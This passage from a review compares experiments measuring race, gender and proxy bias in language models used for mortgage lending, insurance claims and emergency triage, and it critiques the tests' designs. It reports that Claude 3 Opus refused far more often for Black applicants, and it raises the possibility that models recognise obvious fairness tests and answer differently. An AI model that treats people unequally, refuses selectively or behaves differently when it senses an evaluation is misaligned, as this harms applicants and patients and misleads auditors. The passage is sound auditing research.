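| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 0.24 |

Newer and larger models were not reliably fairer. GPT-4 had no approval gap, but the later GPT-4 Turbo had a substantial one. Claude 3 Opus had a much wider gap than the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet.

All eight models proposed higher interest rates for Black applicants, including the three with no significant approval gap. Llama 3 70B approved almost everyone but proposed rates 0.24 percentage points higher for Black applicants, a difference that an audit of approvals alone would have missed.

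Opus also failed to give a usable answer for 26% of the Black versions, even after up to ten attempts, compared with less than 1% of the white versions. When Bowen and colleagues allowed longer replies, these often included the objection that race should play no part in the decision. In a live system, a refusal might send the applicant to a slower manual queue, and only Black applicants would regularly end up there. An audit should therefore count refusals as an outcome instead of dropping them.

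### The neighbourhood as a proxy

A lender is unlikely to give a model an applicant's race, but the model may well be given the property's location. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether location could bias a model's decisions. They started with 42,436 home-purchase applications that lenders in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas had denied in 2023. They kept those from census tracts (small areas defined for the US census) that were at least half Black, at least half Hispanic or at least 30% Asian. For each application, they looked for a tract in the same metropolitan area that was at least 70% white, less than 20% Hispanic and close in average income.

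They then sent the application to the model twice, once with the real tract's minority share and relative income and once with the white tract's, keeping everything about the applicant the same. This produced 8,373 pairs. Four models answered both versions in each pair under four prompts, for a total of 267,936 answers.

All four models are small, with 7 to 8 billion weights. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B are general-purpose models from 2024. The fourth, Llama-Open-Finance 8B, is Llama 3.1 trained further on financial text.

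Agarwal and colleagues ran McNemar's test for each of the 15 combinations of state and minority group. Under the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 denied the minority version significantly more often in all 15, the finance model in 13 and Qwen in 11. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Llama 3.1 and Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where it denied 54.7% of the minority versions and 34.0% of the white ones. This is the most extreme of 60 results, so it overstates the typical gap. Llama 3.1's average gap across the 15 combinations was 12.0 points, or about 10.4 when weighted by the number of pairs in each, while Mistral had almost no gap.

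These effects are large, but there are good reasons to expect smaller ones in practice. The prompt gives the minority share of the neighbourhood as a percentage, which a careful lender would leave out. A model given only an address would have to infer the minority share, and the city test by Bowen and colleagues suggests that the effect would then be much weaker. The prompt also lacks the applicant's credit score, savings and employment history. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a model may rely more on the neighbourhood without this information.

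The two tracts could also differ in relative income by up to 10%, and this figure changed together with the minority share. If the white tracts were slightly richer on average, income would account for some of the gap. A third version that changed only the minority share would have settled this.

The sample is also unusual because lenders had denied every application in it. Bowen and colleagues found the widest gaps among weak applications like these, so the gap among ordinary applicants is probably smaller. When a model approved the white-neighbourhood version of an application and denied the minority-neighbourhood version, the denial matched the lender's decision. The models were lenient more often towards applicants in white neighbourhoods than towards the same applicants in minority neighbourhoods. That is still unequal treatment, but it doesn't show that the models were harsher than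 human underwriters.

### Different reasons for the same denial

Agarwal and colleagues also compared the denial codes in pairs where the model had denied both versions. The minority version usually received more codes. The difference was significant in 14 of the 15 combinations for Llama 3.1, 13 for the finance model, 12 for Mistral and 8 for Qwen. Most differences were small. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, for example, Llama 3.1 gave an average of 2.46 codes for the minority version and 2.27 for the white one.

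Mistral is the most striking case because its decisions looked fair but its reasons differed. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it denied 20.9% of both the minority and white versions, but gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the minority version and 2.56 for the white one. It cited "Other" in 51.3% of the minority denials and 7.7% of the white ones. Those percentages come from only about 78 pairs, but Mistral cited "Other" significantly more often for the minority version in 11 of the 15 combinations.

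Applicants can't tell what to fix from a denial marked "Other", and they can't dispute it. US rules require lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for a denial, so a lender that passed on this code without explanation might also break the law.

The models often gave reasons that the file couldn't support:

- Llama 3.1 cited collateral more often for the minority version in 13 of 15 combinations, although the loan-to-value ratio was identical in both versions.
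- The finance model cited credit history in 52.6% of denials for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% for the matched white ones. The prompt contained no credit history at all, so the model was inventing this reason for both versions and inventing it more often for one.
- The finance model also cited insufficient cash more often for minority neighbourhoods in eight combinations. The widest gap, 50.0% against 19.4% for Hispanic neighbourhoods in Georgia, comes from at most 36 pairs.
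- Qwen cited an incomplete application in 78.1% of denials for Black neighbourhoods in Illinois and 66.7% for the white ones, again for identical files.

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the models had learned these habits from lenders by comparing the models' codes with those the lender had given for the same application. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of codes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lender cites debts and collateral and the model cites debts and credit history, the score is 1/3. Average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.40, which is poor agreement. For three of the models, agreement was slightly worse for the minority version, even though that was the version the lender had seen. So the extra reasons were mostly not ones the lender had given. Agarwal and colleagues also point to research showing that lenders are less likely to cite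 collateral when they deny applicants of colour, whereas the models were more likely to. Lenders do use "Other" more often for those applicants, so the models may have learned that habit from them.

These findings come only from model outputs, but from a part of the output that many audits ignore. They don't show why a model denied a loan, because the model writes each code after its decision, and the code may have little to do with what drove that decision.

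### Telling the model to be fair

If an instruction in the prompt could remove bias, lenders would have a cheap remedy. The two mortgage experiments disagree on whether it works.

Bowen and colleagues added one sentence before each question to GPT-4 Turbo: "You should use no bias in making this decision." The approval gap disappeared at both low and high credit scores, and the interest gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. The instruction also lowered rates for white applicants by 0.11 points, so it did more than narrow the racial gap. A sentence telling the model to comply with fair lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest gap. The researchers tried these instructions only on GPT-4 Turbo.

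Agarwal and colleagues tested three instructions on each model. The first asked for fair decisions that comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending. The second told the model to use only the applicant's finances and ignore the neighbourhood. The third told the model to act as a fair lending examiner and warned that letting neighbourhood demographics influence a decision would be illegal. The table shows the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points.

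| Instruction | Llama 3.1 | Finance model | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Be fair | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

No instruction narrowed the gap for all four models, and several widened it. The models also gave vaguer reasons under the general appeal to fairness. "Other" appeared significantly more often for the minority version in 35 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group, up from 20. Under this instruction, Qwen gave fewer specific reasons for minority neighbourhoods but cited "Other" far more often.

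The instruction to ignore the neighbourhood worked best. It halved Llama 3.1's gap and changed the other gaps little. The number of combinations with a bias towards "Other" fell from 20 to 15, and the number with significantly more reasons for the minority version fell from 47 to 23. But the instruction also led Llama 3.1 to cite credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods in 10 of the 15 combinations, a difference the model had not shown before.

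Several differences between the experiments could explain why a single sentence worked so much better for Bowen and colleagues. Their model, GPT-4 Turbo, is far more capable than those Agarwal and colleagues used, and a label that says "Black" may be easier to disregard on request than a percentage among other figures. Bowen and colleagues also placed the instruction directly before each question. Agarwal and colleagues put theirs in the system message, a block of general instructions at the start, and used a chat format that their models had not been trained on, which may have weakened its effect. The experiments don't show which of these differences mattered. A lender that relies on such an instruction would have to test it on its own model and prompt, and check the reasons as well as the decisions.

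### Gender in car insurance claims

Huang and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on insurance, using 1,388 vehicle claims with photographs of the damage from a public dataset. They set the gender field in each claim to male, female, non-binary or not specified. They also wrote the prompt with and without a matching name (James, Mary, Alex or Taylor), and with and without a short account of the accident, which GPT-4o had written in advance with no hint of gender. This 4 × 2 × 2 design produced 16 versions of each claim. Six models evaluated each version once, for a total of 133,248 evaluations.

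For each model, Huang and colleagues compared every pair of genders on three outcomes (payout, eligibility and damage severity) within each of the four name and account settings. This gave 72 comparisons per model and 432 in all. Nine differences were significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction within each model and outcome.

| Model | Prompt includes | Who did better | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
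| GPT-4o | Name and account | Not specified over female | $157 |
| GPT-4o | Name and account | Not specified over non-binary | $142 |
| GPT-4o | Name only | Not specified over female | $288 |
| GPT-4o | Name only | Not specified over non-binary | $242 |
| GPT-4o | Name only | Not specified over male | $147 |
| GPT-4o | Name only | Male over female | $128 |
| GPT-4o | Account only | Non-binary over male | $236 |
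| GPT-5 | Name only | Not specified over male | $136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Account only | Non-binary over not specified | 91.2% against 89.4% eligible |

When the prompt included both the name and the account, no model treated men and women significantly differently. All six models would therefore have passed an audit that used only this fullest prompt and compared only men and women. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had no significant differences in any setting.

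GPT-4o favoured claimants of unspecified gender by $142 to $288. The paper's abstract gives the range as $128 to $288, but $128 is the difference between men and women. Huang and colleagues calculate that if 1% to 2% of claimants leave their gender unspecified, these differences would shift about $200,000 to $950,000 a year at an insurer with 165,000 claims. The gap between men and women would affect many more people. If half of those claims came from women, $128 per claim would add up to more than $10 million a year. This gap appeared only when the prompt gave a name without an account of the accident, but an insurer could easily set up its system that way.

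In the cases with a name, GPT-4o may have been favouring the name Taylor rather than responding to gender. Each gender had only one name, and "not specified" always came with Taylor. When Huang and colleagues removed the names, the advantage for unspecified gender was no longer significant. Using several names per category would have shown whether the model favoured Taylor. The $236 advantage for non-binary claimants over men is stronger evidence that the gender field had an effect, because it appeared in cases without names.

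The lack of a significant difference between men and women is also weaker evidence of fairness than it may seem. The reported p-values imply standard errors of roughly $40 to $80 for these payout comparisons, so a true gap of $100 would often have gone undetected, even with 1,388 pairs. Similarly, finding a significant effect under one prompt but not another doesn't prove that the prompt changed the effect, and Huang and colleagues didn't test for such a change directly.

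The researchers suggest several explanations for GPT-4o's behaviour, including associations in its training text and the preferences of the people who rated its answers during training. They couldn't test any of these explanations without internal access. The dataset also has no agreed correct payout, so the experiment shows that the model paid different amounts for the same damage but not which amount was wrong.

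### Other insurance decisions

*AI-Based Claims Handling* (Winder, Hommel and Hildebrand, 2025) covered more kinds of insurance. It compared models with human clerks on standard exam cases, tested accuracy and bias on simulated claims in four areas of insurance, and compared the models' assessments of real claims with those of an expert claims administrator. The main results were for accuracy, which was close to perfect on simple claims and up to 94% on complex ones. According to Huang and colleagues, the bias test only compared men with women and used a single prompt. High accuracy is weak evidence of fairness, because a model that gets 94% of claims right could still make most of its mistakes at the expense of one group.

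Health insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction* examines language models making these decisions for one type of surgery. It cites earlier work in which models recommended invasive procedures more often for patients described as Black, LGBTQIA+ or homeless. But that work concerns medical advice, and a model that recommends more surgery when advising doctors might not approve more of it when deciding for an insurer.

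There appears to be no published experiment on bias in language models that underwrite insurance or set premiums. The closest evidence on pricing is an audit, cited by Huang and colleagues, in which eight models recommended pay for 480,000 freelancer profiles. The audit found no gender discrimination but substantial differences by location and age. Insurers may have legitimate reasons to use location and age in pricing, so an experiment on premiums would need to separate justified differences from unjustified ones.

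### Domain, attribute and model age

Language models appeared more biased in the mortgage experiments than in the insurance claims experiment, but the mortgage experiments mainly tested race, while the claims experiment tested gender. The results for gender were similar. Bowen and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women applying for mortgages, and Huang and colleagues found a significant difference in only one of the six models they tested on claims. These experiments don't show whether a model that penalises Black borrowers would also underpay Black claimants. The photograph and the repair cost might leave less room for bias in claims decisions, but testing this would require a claims experiment that varies race.

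The age of the models creates a similar problem. All the large racial gaps come from models released in 2023 and 2024 or from small open ones. Agarwal and colleagues also cite an experiment on simulated mortgage applicants whose race was explicitly stated, which found gaps larger than those in historical lending. Results on more recent models look better. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the claims experiment, accounts for seven of the nine differences. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) varied only names in hiring, lending and triage cases, and none of its 36 planned comparisons across five models was statistically significant after correction. AgentFairBench also found no consistent difference in loan decisions.

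The tests changed along with the models, so it's unclear whether newer models are fairer. The newer lending tests signalled race through names, which is a much weaker signal than stating it. GPT-4 Turbo had a gap of 8.5 points when race was stated, but only 1.3 points when names signalled it. If 9% of decisions flip between names, an auditor needs about 4,200 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 1.3 points, and AgentFairBench had only 12 loan profiles. Similarly, Claude 4 Sonnet had no significant gender gap in insurance claims, but that doesn't show that Anthropic fixed the racial gap of almost 10 points that Claude 3 Opus had in mortgage approvals.

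Running the stated-race mortgage test on current models would help separate these explanations. The test takes only 6,000 short answers per model, and researchers could then repeat it on the same applications with names instead of stated race.

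## Experiments on emergency triage

In most triage experiments, language models changed some patients' urgency ratings or care when only the patients' identity changed. Which groups were worse off varied between experiments. One model rated women as less urgent than otherwise identical men about twice as often as the reverse, while other models favoured women. Models also sometimes rated homeless patients as more urgent than patients with a home.

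### Five levels of urgency

The Emergency Severity Index puts the sickest patients in its first two levels. Level 1 patients need an immediate life-saving intervention, and level 2 covers high-risk situations, confusion, and severe pain or distress. The remaining patients are stable, so the nurse ranks them by how many resources they will probably need, such as laboratory tests, scans or intravenous fluids. Level 3 is for two or more resources, level 4 for one and level 5 for none. Zhang (2026) reports in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* that 80% to 94% of US hospitals use the index.

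Undertriage is usually the more dangerous mistake. A patient with a heart attack who is rated level 3 may sit in the waiting room while the damage becomes permanent. Overtriage, or rating a patient as more urgent than they are, takes beds and staff away from others and can lead to unnecessary tests. Patients share one queue, so a model that overrates the urgency of one group makes everyone else wait longer.

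### Race, income and housing

Omar, Soffer and colleagues ran the largest experiment, which *Nature Medicine* published in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half invented, and repeated each case with 32 patient profiles. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations on triage priority, tests, treatment and mental health assessment, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, a summary from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution.

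The models steered patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures and mental health evaluations more often, even when these weren't clinically necessary. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further testing more often for low-income patients. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that these differences didn't match what doctors would recommend, and that a changed prompt reduced bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o. Apart from the income result, the main problem was unneeded care rather than undertriage. With 1.7 million outputs, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the number of outputs doesn't show how large the problem is. Mount Sinai describes the changes in recommendations as occasional.

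Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tested seven models for bias across combinations of race and sex. They started with 205 patients of a Boston hospital, dropped those with mostly missing data, and gave each remaining patient 12 profiles (two sexes by six racial groups). GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet rated women as significantly more urgent than men. GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and white men 3.05 (lower levels are more urgent). Lee and colleagues write that white men were the lowest priority for every model, but their averages show this for only three of the seven, with a tie in one. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant differences. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected some models, but they couldn't check this without access to the models' internals.

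### EQUITRIAGE

*EQUITRIAGE*, by Richard Young and Alice Matthews, tested the effect of gender on a much larger set of cases. They turned records from the same Boston hospital into 9,368 short descriptions, each with the patient's age, main complaint, vital signs, history and medications, and added an invented first name. They wrote a second version of 9,346 descriptions with the opposite gender and a name from the same racial group. They left the other 22 unpaired because the complaint, such as a prostate problem, occurs in only one sex. Five models rated every version at temperature zero.

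| Model | Flip rate | Ratio (95% interval) | Net gap against women |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 (1.90 to 2.44) | 4.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.52) | 1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 (0.98 to 1.27) | 0.5 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.03) | −0.5 points |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 (0.87 to 0.98) | −1.8 points |

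The ratio is the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent rating, divided by the number in which the man did. The last column is the first number minus the second, as a share of all pairs. It equals $f(r-1)/(r+1)$, where $f$ is the flip rate and $r$ is the ratio, and a negative value means that men got the less urgent rating more often.

DeepSeek-V3.1 disadvantaged women most clearly, especially those with chest pain. For that complaint, it rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man as less urgent in 10, a ratio of 9.1. Gemini 3 Flash had a ratio of 4.83 for chest pain. The two models' ratios for psychiatric complaints were only 1.45 and 1.20, although the researchers had expected an equally strong effect there.

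### Why a flip rate of 44% can come without much bias

Nemotron 3 Super changed its rating in about 4,100 pairs. The woman did worse in roughly 1,960 of them and the man in roughly 2,130, so most of the changes cancel out. When ratings change this often, there can be a real gap even if the ratio of the two counts is close to 1. Nemotron's net gap against men is about as large as Gemini's against women, though the estimate is less precise.

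Random variation would produce this pattern, and another condition in the experiment suggests that it did. The researchers removed the name, age and gender and replaced "he" and "she" with "they", which should have made the two versions of each pair identical. Any remaining flips were therefore noise, unless the researchers missed a gendered word. The flip rate was 0.5% for Gemini, 4.8% for GPT-4.1 Nano, 11.9% for DeepSeek, 13.5% for Mistral and 63.5% for Nemotron.

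It seems more natural to read these figures as noise floors than as evidence that hiding identity helps some models and not others, which is how *EQUITRIAGE* presents them. The researchers measured noise directly only on Gemini, which changed 2 of 499 ratings when it received the same case twice. They had assumed that noise would stay below 5% for every model, but for three of the five it probably didn't. The floor may be lower when the description is complete, since a model with more information may rate the same case more consistently.

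On this reading, gender affected the direction of DeepSeek's flips much more than their rate. The flip rate was 12% whether or not the model could see the patient's gender, but the flips went against women by 2.15 to 1 when gender was visible and split evenly when it was hidden.

### Hiding identity, asking for fairness and asking for reasoning

The researchers also tried a prompt that told the model to ignore demographics and one that asked it to reason step by step. The table gives the net gap against women in percentage points, calculated as before.

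| Model | Ordinary prompt | Identity hidden | Told to be fair | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 | 0.0 | −4.2 | −3.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | −1.8 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −3.4 |

Hiding identity removed the gap in both models that had disadvantaged women. Mistral's −0.5 in that column can only be chance, so a gap of that size deserves little weight. Hiding identity also lowered agreement with the nurses' original ratings. Weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalises larger disagreements more, barely changed for Gemini but fell from 0.54 to 0.45 for DeepSeek and from 0.44 to 0.21 for Nemotron. Some of that loss probably comes from removing age, which a triage nurse needs to know.

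Telling the models to be fair barely helped DeepSeek and raised GPT-4.1 Nano's flip rate from 9.9% to 38.1%, with men doing worse. Asking for step-by-step reasoning was more damaging. It reduced all five models' agreement with the nurses and raised flip rates to between 47% and 64% for four of them. DeepSeek's ratio improved from 2.15 to 1.35, but the model changed so many more ratings that the net gap against women nearly doubled.

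Gemini put 93% of patients in level 1 under this prompt, so its gap of zero isn't a sign of fairness. The researchers think that listing risk factors led the models to treat each one as a reason for more urgency. A result this extreme could also come from a software error, such as reading the "1" of a numbered list as the rating, so the raw answers would need checking.

Lee and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced bias. The gap between men and women in GPT-4o mini disappeared, and Claude 3 Sonnet no longer showed significant differences, though racial differences remained in both GPT models. Their step-by-step prompt included detailed triage guidelines, whereas the one in *EQUITRIAGE* listed four general steps. Benning and colleagues also got their best results by leading models through the triage rules, so the improvement may come from the rules rather than the reasoning.

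### Separating the name from the gender

The main test changed the name and the gender together. To see which one mattered, the researchers changed them separately for the two models that had disadvantaged women.

| Change | DeepSeek flip rate | DeepSeek ratio | Gemini flip rate | Gemini ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and gender | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| Gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 | 19.2% | 1.00 |
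| Name only, same gender | 9.9% | 1.02 | 18.5% | 0.82 |

They conclude that the same bias has different causes in the two models. Changing the stated gender alone produces the bias in DeepSeek, but in Gemini it appears only when the name and gender change together. If so, a fix that works on one model could fail on the other.

The DeepSeek result is solid, but the Gemini result is doubtful. Changing one detail flipped more ratings than changing both, which is odd. The researchers ran the separate tests of Gemini on a different company's servers from the main test, then compared the new answers with the original ones. Much of the 18% to 19% may therefore come from the change of servers.

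A further test removed name and gender but kept age, and DeepSeek's ratio was still 1.25. The researchers attribute the remaining disparity to age. This explanation is doubtful because both versions of a pair give the same age. The test compared each case with its original, which still stated the gender, so the 1.25 may reflect bias in the original ratings.

### Two fairness measures that missed the bias

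DeepSeek would have passed an audit based on group averages. The shares of men and women it placed in levels 1 and 2 differed by 2.4 percentage points, and the researchers had decided before they began that a difference of up to 5 points was acceptable.

DeepSeek also did well on calibration. At each triage level, the researchers compared the shares of men and women whom the hospital later admitted, counting transfers and deaths as admissions. DeepSeek's largest difference between men and women at any level was 1.3 percentage points, which tied for the smallest of the five models.

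Suppose a hospital admits 58% of the 1,000 women who belong in level 2 and 43% of the 1,000 who belong in level 3. A biased model moves 44 women from level 2 to level 3, and half of them need admission. These 44 women wait longer than they should, but the admission rate among women rises only to 58.4% in level 2 and 43.3% in level 3, and neither change would stand out.

### Details that stand in for a group

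To look for proxies, Zhang added one sentence to each of 220 descriptions of emergency visits. The sentences covered 32 topics, such as insurance, housing and how the patient arrived, with a favourable and an unfavourable version for each topic. For about three-quarters of the topics, GPT-4o mini gave the two versions significantly different average ratings.

The model gave more urgent ratings when it was told that a patient had arrived by ambulance. In the hospital's records, white patients were more likely to come by ambulance than Black patients of the same urgency, so the model could favour white patients without knowing anyone's race. This would be disparate impact rather than disparate treatment. But some of the added sentences also had medical content. For example, the uninsured patient "reports delaying care due to cost concerns", and a nurse might reasonably take that delay into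 account.

The way a clinician words a patient's notes can also affect a model's decisions. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, on treatment decisions for sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They rewrote neutral notes in language that doubted, blamed or belittled the patient. For example, a man who "still has 10/10 pain" became one who "is insisting" that he does. All nine models recommended less intensive care when given the rewritten notes. A single such sentence shifted decisions, and adding more shifted them further. The effect was far larger than that of the patient's race, age or gender. Having the model reason for longer reduced the effect somewhat, and having it first rewrite the note in neutral terms reduced it less.

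Some rewrites changed the facts as well as the tone. "Narcotic dependent" means something different from needing opioids during eight to ten pain crises a year. Still, if clinicians write this way more often about one group, even a model that ignores race will give that group less care.

### Children's triage

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, ran a similar test on 352 children's visits. They first ran every case five times and dropped one of their ten models because it gave the same answer all five times in fewer than 4% of cases. They then added a single line of context to each case, although the prompt told the models to ignore such information. The added line changed between 5% and 41% of ratings, depending on the model. Larger models and models trained on medical text were not reliably steadier.

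These figures compare cases with and without an extra line, so they partly measure how a model reacts to any extra line. Comparing two versions of the line is more informative. For the small general model Qwen2.5 7B, "white" and "Black" had almost the same effect, but the two housing lines had very different effects. A line about stable housing made 18.2% of ratings less urgent and 0.6% more urgent, while a line about homelessness made 2.6% less urgent and 15.6% more urgent. This is a net difference of about 31 percentage points towards more urgent ratings for homeless children. Children who needed an interpreter also got more urgent ratings than English speakers.

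Further training on about 117,000 triage cases with nurses' ratings made the same Qwen model the steadiest of those tested and cut its housing difference to about 4 points. A model could also show a small difference by ignoring everything after the main description, so Aljohani and colleagues added lines that should change the rating. When the added line described a child having a seizure, the retrained model moved every case to a more urgent level.

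### Pain treatment

Doctors in the United States have long undertreated pain in patients from racial minorities, and a model could learn this bias from their writing. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models for it, some with several settings. The models rated pain and made decisions about opioid treatment for six cases the researchers had prepared and, in most configurations, another 50 written by a clinician. Each case appeared in versions covering four races and two sexes, which were either stated or suggested by the patient's name.

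None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man was significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. With correction only within each model, six were significant, all favouring Black patients. On the clinician's cases, the data ruled out a difference of more than about a quarter of a point on the ten-point pain scale. The opioid results were less conclusive, and the least precise comparison did not rule out a difference of 16 percentage points in how often the model offered one. The choice of model mattered much more, since for the same white male patients one model recommended the high dose in 6% of answers and another in 93%.

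This is good evidence against a large racial bias in short, clean pain cases, and it agrees with Vohra and Ravikiran's null result for triage. It doesn't contradict the work on stigmatising notes, because these cases contained no stigmatising language.

In a pilot, the case included the patient's own pain score, and the models repeated that number in 61% to 100% of answers. A test that included the score could not have found bias, so the researchers removed the score before the main study.

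### What counts as the right answer

As with the insurance payouts, a changed rating doesn't show which version of the case the model got wrong unless the auditor has a correct rating to compare it with. When DeepSeek rated a woman level 3 and an otherwise identical man level 2, it may have underrated her urgency or overrated his.

*EQUITRIAGE* used nurses' original ratings, which are imperfect. Zhang cites a study of more than five million visits in which nurses misjudged about a third of the most urgent cases, and Black men were 41% more likely than white women to be undertriaged. A model that agreed perfectly with such ratings would reproduce their bias.

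Lee and colleagues measured accuracy against three kinds of reference. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o matched 79% of the answers in the official triage handbook, 57% of the Boston nurses' ratings and 52% of the ratings that Korean experts had agreed on afterwards. The cases differed as well as the references, but a good score on textbook cases doesn't carry over to real patients.

Omar and colleagues compared the models with doctors' judgement. In the pain study, the clinician chose a low dose of an opioid in all 50 cases, so the study couldn't show whether a model withholds opioids when it should.

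Auditors can judge triage decisions by what later happened to the patient, which avoids relying on anyone's opinion at arrival. Young and Matthews describe a 2026 triage audit of this kind by Jarrett and colleagues, in which psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use and age led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. However, outcomes are an imperfect standard because they depend partly on care. Doctors decide whom to admit, and a patient may do well because a nurse rated the case as urgent.

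### When sex or age should change the rating

Lee and colleagues assumed that sex and race should never change a rating because the index has no explicit rules for them, though they conceded that sex sometimes matters. Zhang's version of the rules does include sex indirectly, by listing possible ectopic pregnancy under level 2. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025), a study of human triage in Bordeaux, also accepts that some differences may be clinically appropriate. Aljohani and colleagues use the term "potential bias" only for details with no medical relevance, such as insurance, and treat a recent hospital stay or an ambulance crew's warning separately.

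Chest pain is a harder case. Middle-aged men have more heart attacks than women of the same age, so one could argue that a model is right to rate men as more urgent. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) offers a way to examine this, by splitting a triage decision into the probability $p$ that the patient needs emergency care and a judgement that missing an emergency is $r$ times as bad as an unnecessary referral. Sending the patient to emergency care is then the better choice when $pr>1-p$, or

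$$p>\frac{1}{1+r}.$$

If missing a heart attack is 49 times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold for referral is a 2% chance of one. A man with an 8% chance and a woman with a 5% chance are well above it, so both should get emergency care. A difference in risk justifies a different decision only when the threshold lies between the two probabilities, which will be rare when missing an emergency is so much worse than a needless referral.

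Base rates also don't explain Gemini's results well. Across all complaints, its ratio rose from 0.91 for patients under 45 to 2.13 for those aged 65 and over, even though men's and women's risks of heart disease become more similar with age.

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* asked each model for the probability and the decision in separate queries, then worked out which value of $r$ best explained its decisions. An auditor could do the same for men and women separately. If the model gave both the same probability but referred fewer women, it would be applying a higher threshold to women, which no difference in medical risk could justify.

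## How the design of a test changes its result

Audits of language models disagree about the direction of bias as well as its size. Gaebler and colleagues found a slight advantage for women and minority applicants, while Salinas and colleagues found the reverse. Lukk (2026) points out in *FairFund-Bench* that the two audits tested some of the same models, and that audits of GPT-3.5 alone have reached opposite conclusions.

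Test results probably differ partly because the models tested vary in age and some tests signal race more clearly than others. The format of the answer may also matter, but the best test of this in lending and triage was not sensitive enough to settle the question. Models can usually identify an obvious fairness test, though there is little direct evidence that this hides bias in their decisions.

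### Old and new models on the same cases

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models the same 24,024 pairs of job applicants, with the two applicants in each pair differing only in name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced white-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than Black-sounding ones. Of the 13 later models, none significantly favoured white names and nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Seven of those nine results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The gender results also shifted, from favouring men to mostly favouring women.

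A single 2023 model can't establish a trend, and the reversal doesn't carry over to lending. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest advantage for Black names in this hiring test, but the largest gap against minority neighbourhoods in the mortgage experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Either the change of task or the change of signal, from names to neighbourhoods, could explain the different results.

A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeated one audit three times over 13 months and found a significantly different pattern of bias under the same model identifier a year later. Models that replaced retired ones had the same bias as their predecessors, but its size and form differed.

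### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Lukk tested whether the question's format could explain why the audits contradicted each other. Fourteen models read 600 invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. The names in the appeals signalled race and gender. The models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, or divided $10,000 among several appeals.

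When rating, the models gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 more and Asian claimants 0.05 more. When ranking, they showed a small reversal that was clear only for Asian claimants. They placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions behind white claimants, equivalent to losing one place in every 15 rankings. The gap for Hispanic claimants was 0.044 positions, which was not quite significant, and there was no significant gap for Black claimants.

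When the models divided money among claimants whose appeals were identical except for the names, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. Lukk then disguised the test by giving each claimant a different story. Equal splits across race fell to 2%, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the obvious test, or may have seen similar bias tests in training. A third possibility is that an equal split is the right answer to identical appeals. Some of the increase could also be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction. Random variation can only add to that average, and amounts probably vary more when the stories differ. For comparison, people who had lost income through no fault of their own received $469 more than those who had caused their own hardship.

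### Five recent models in hiring, lending and triage

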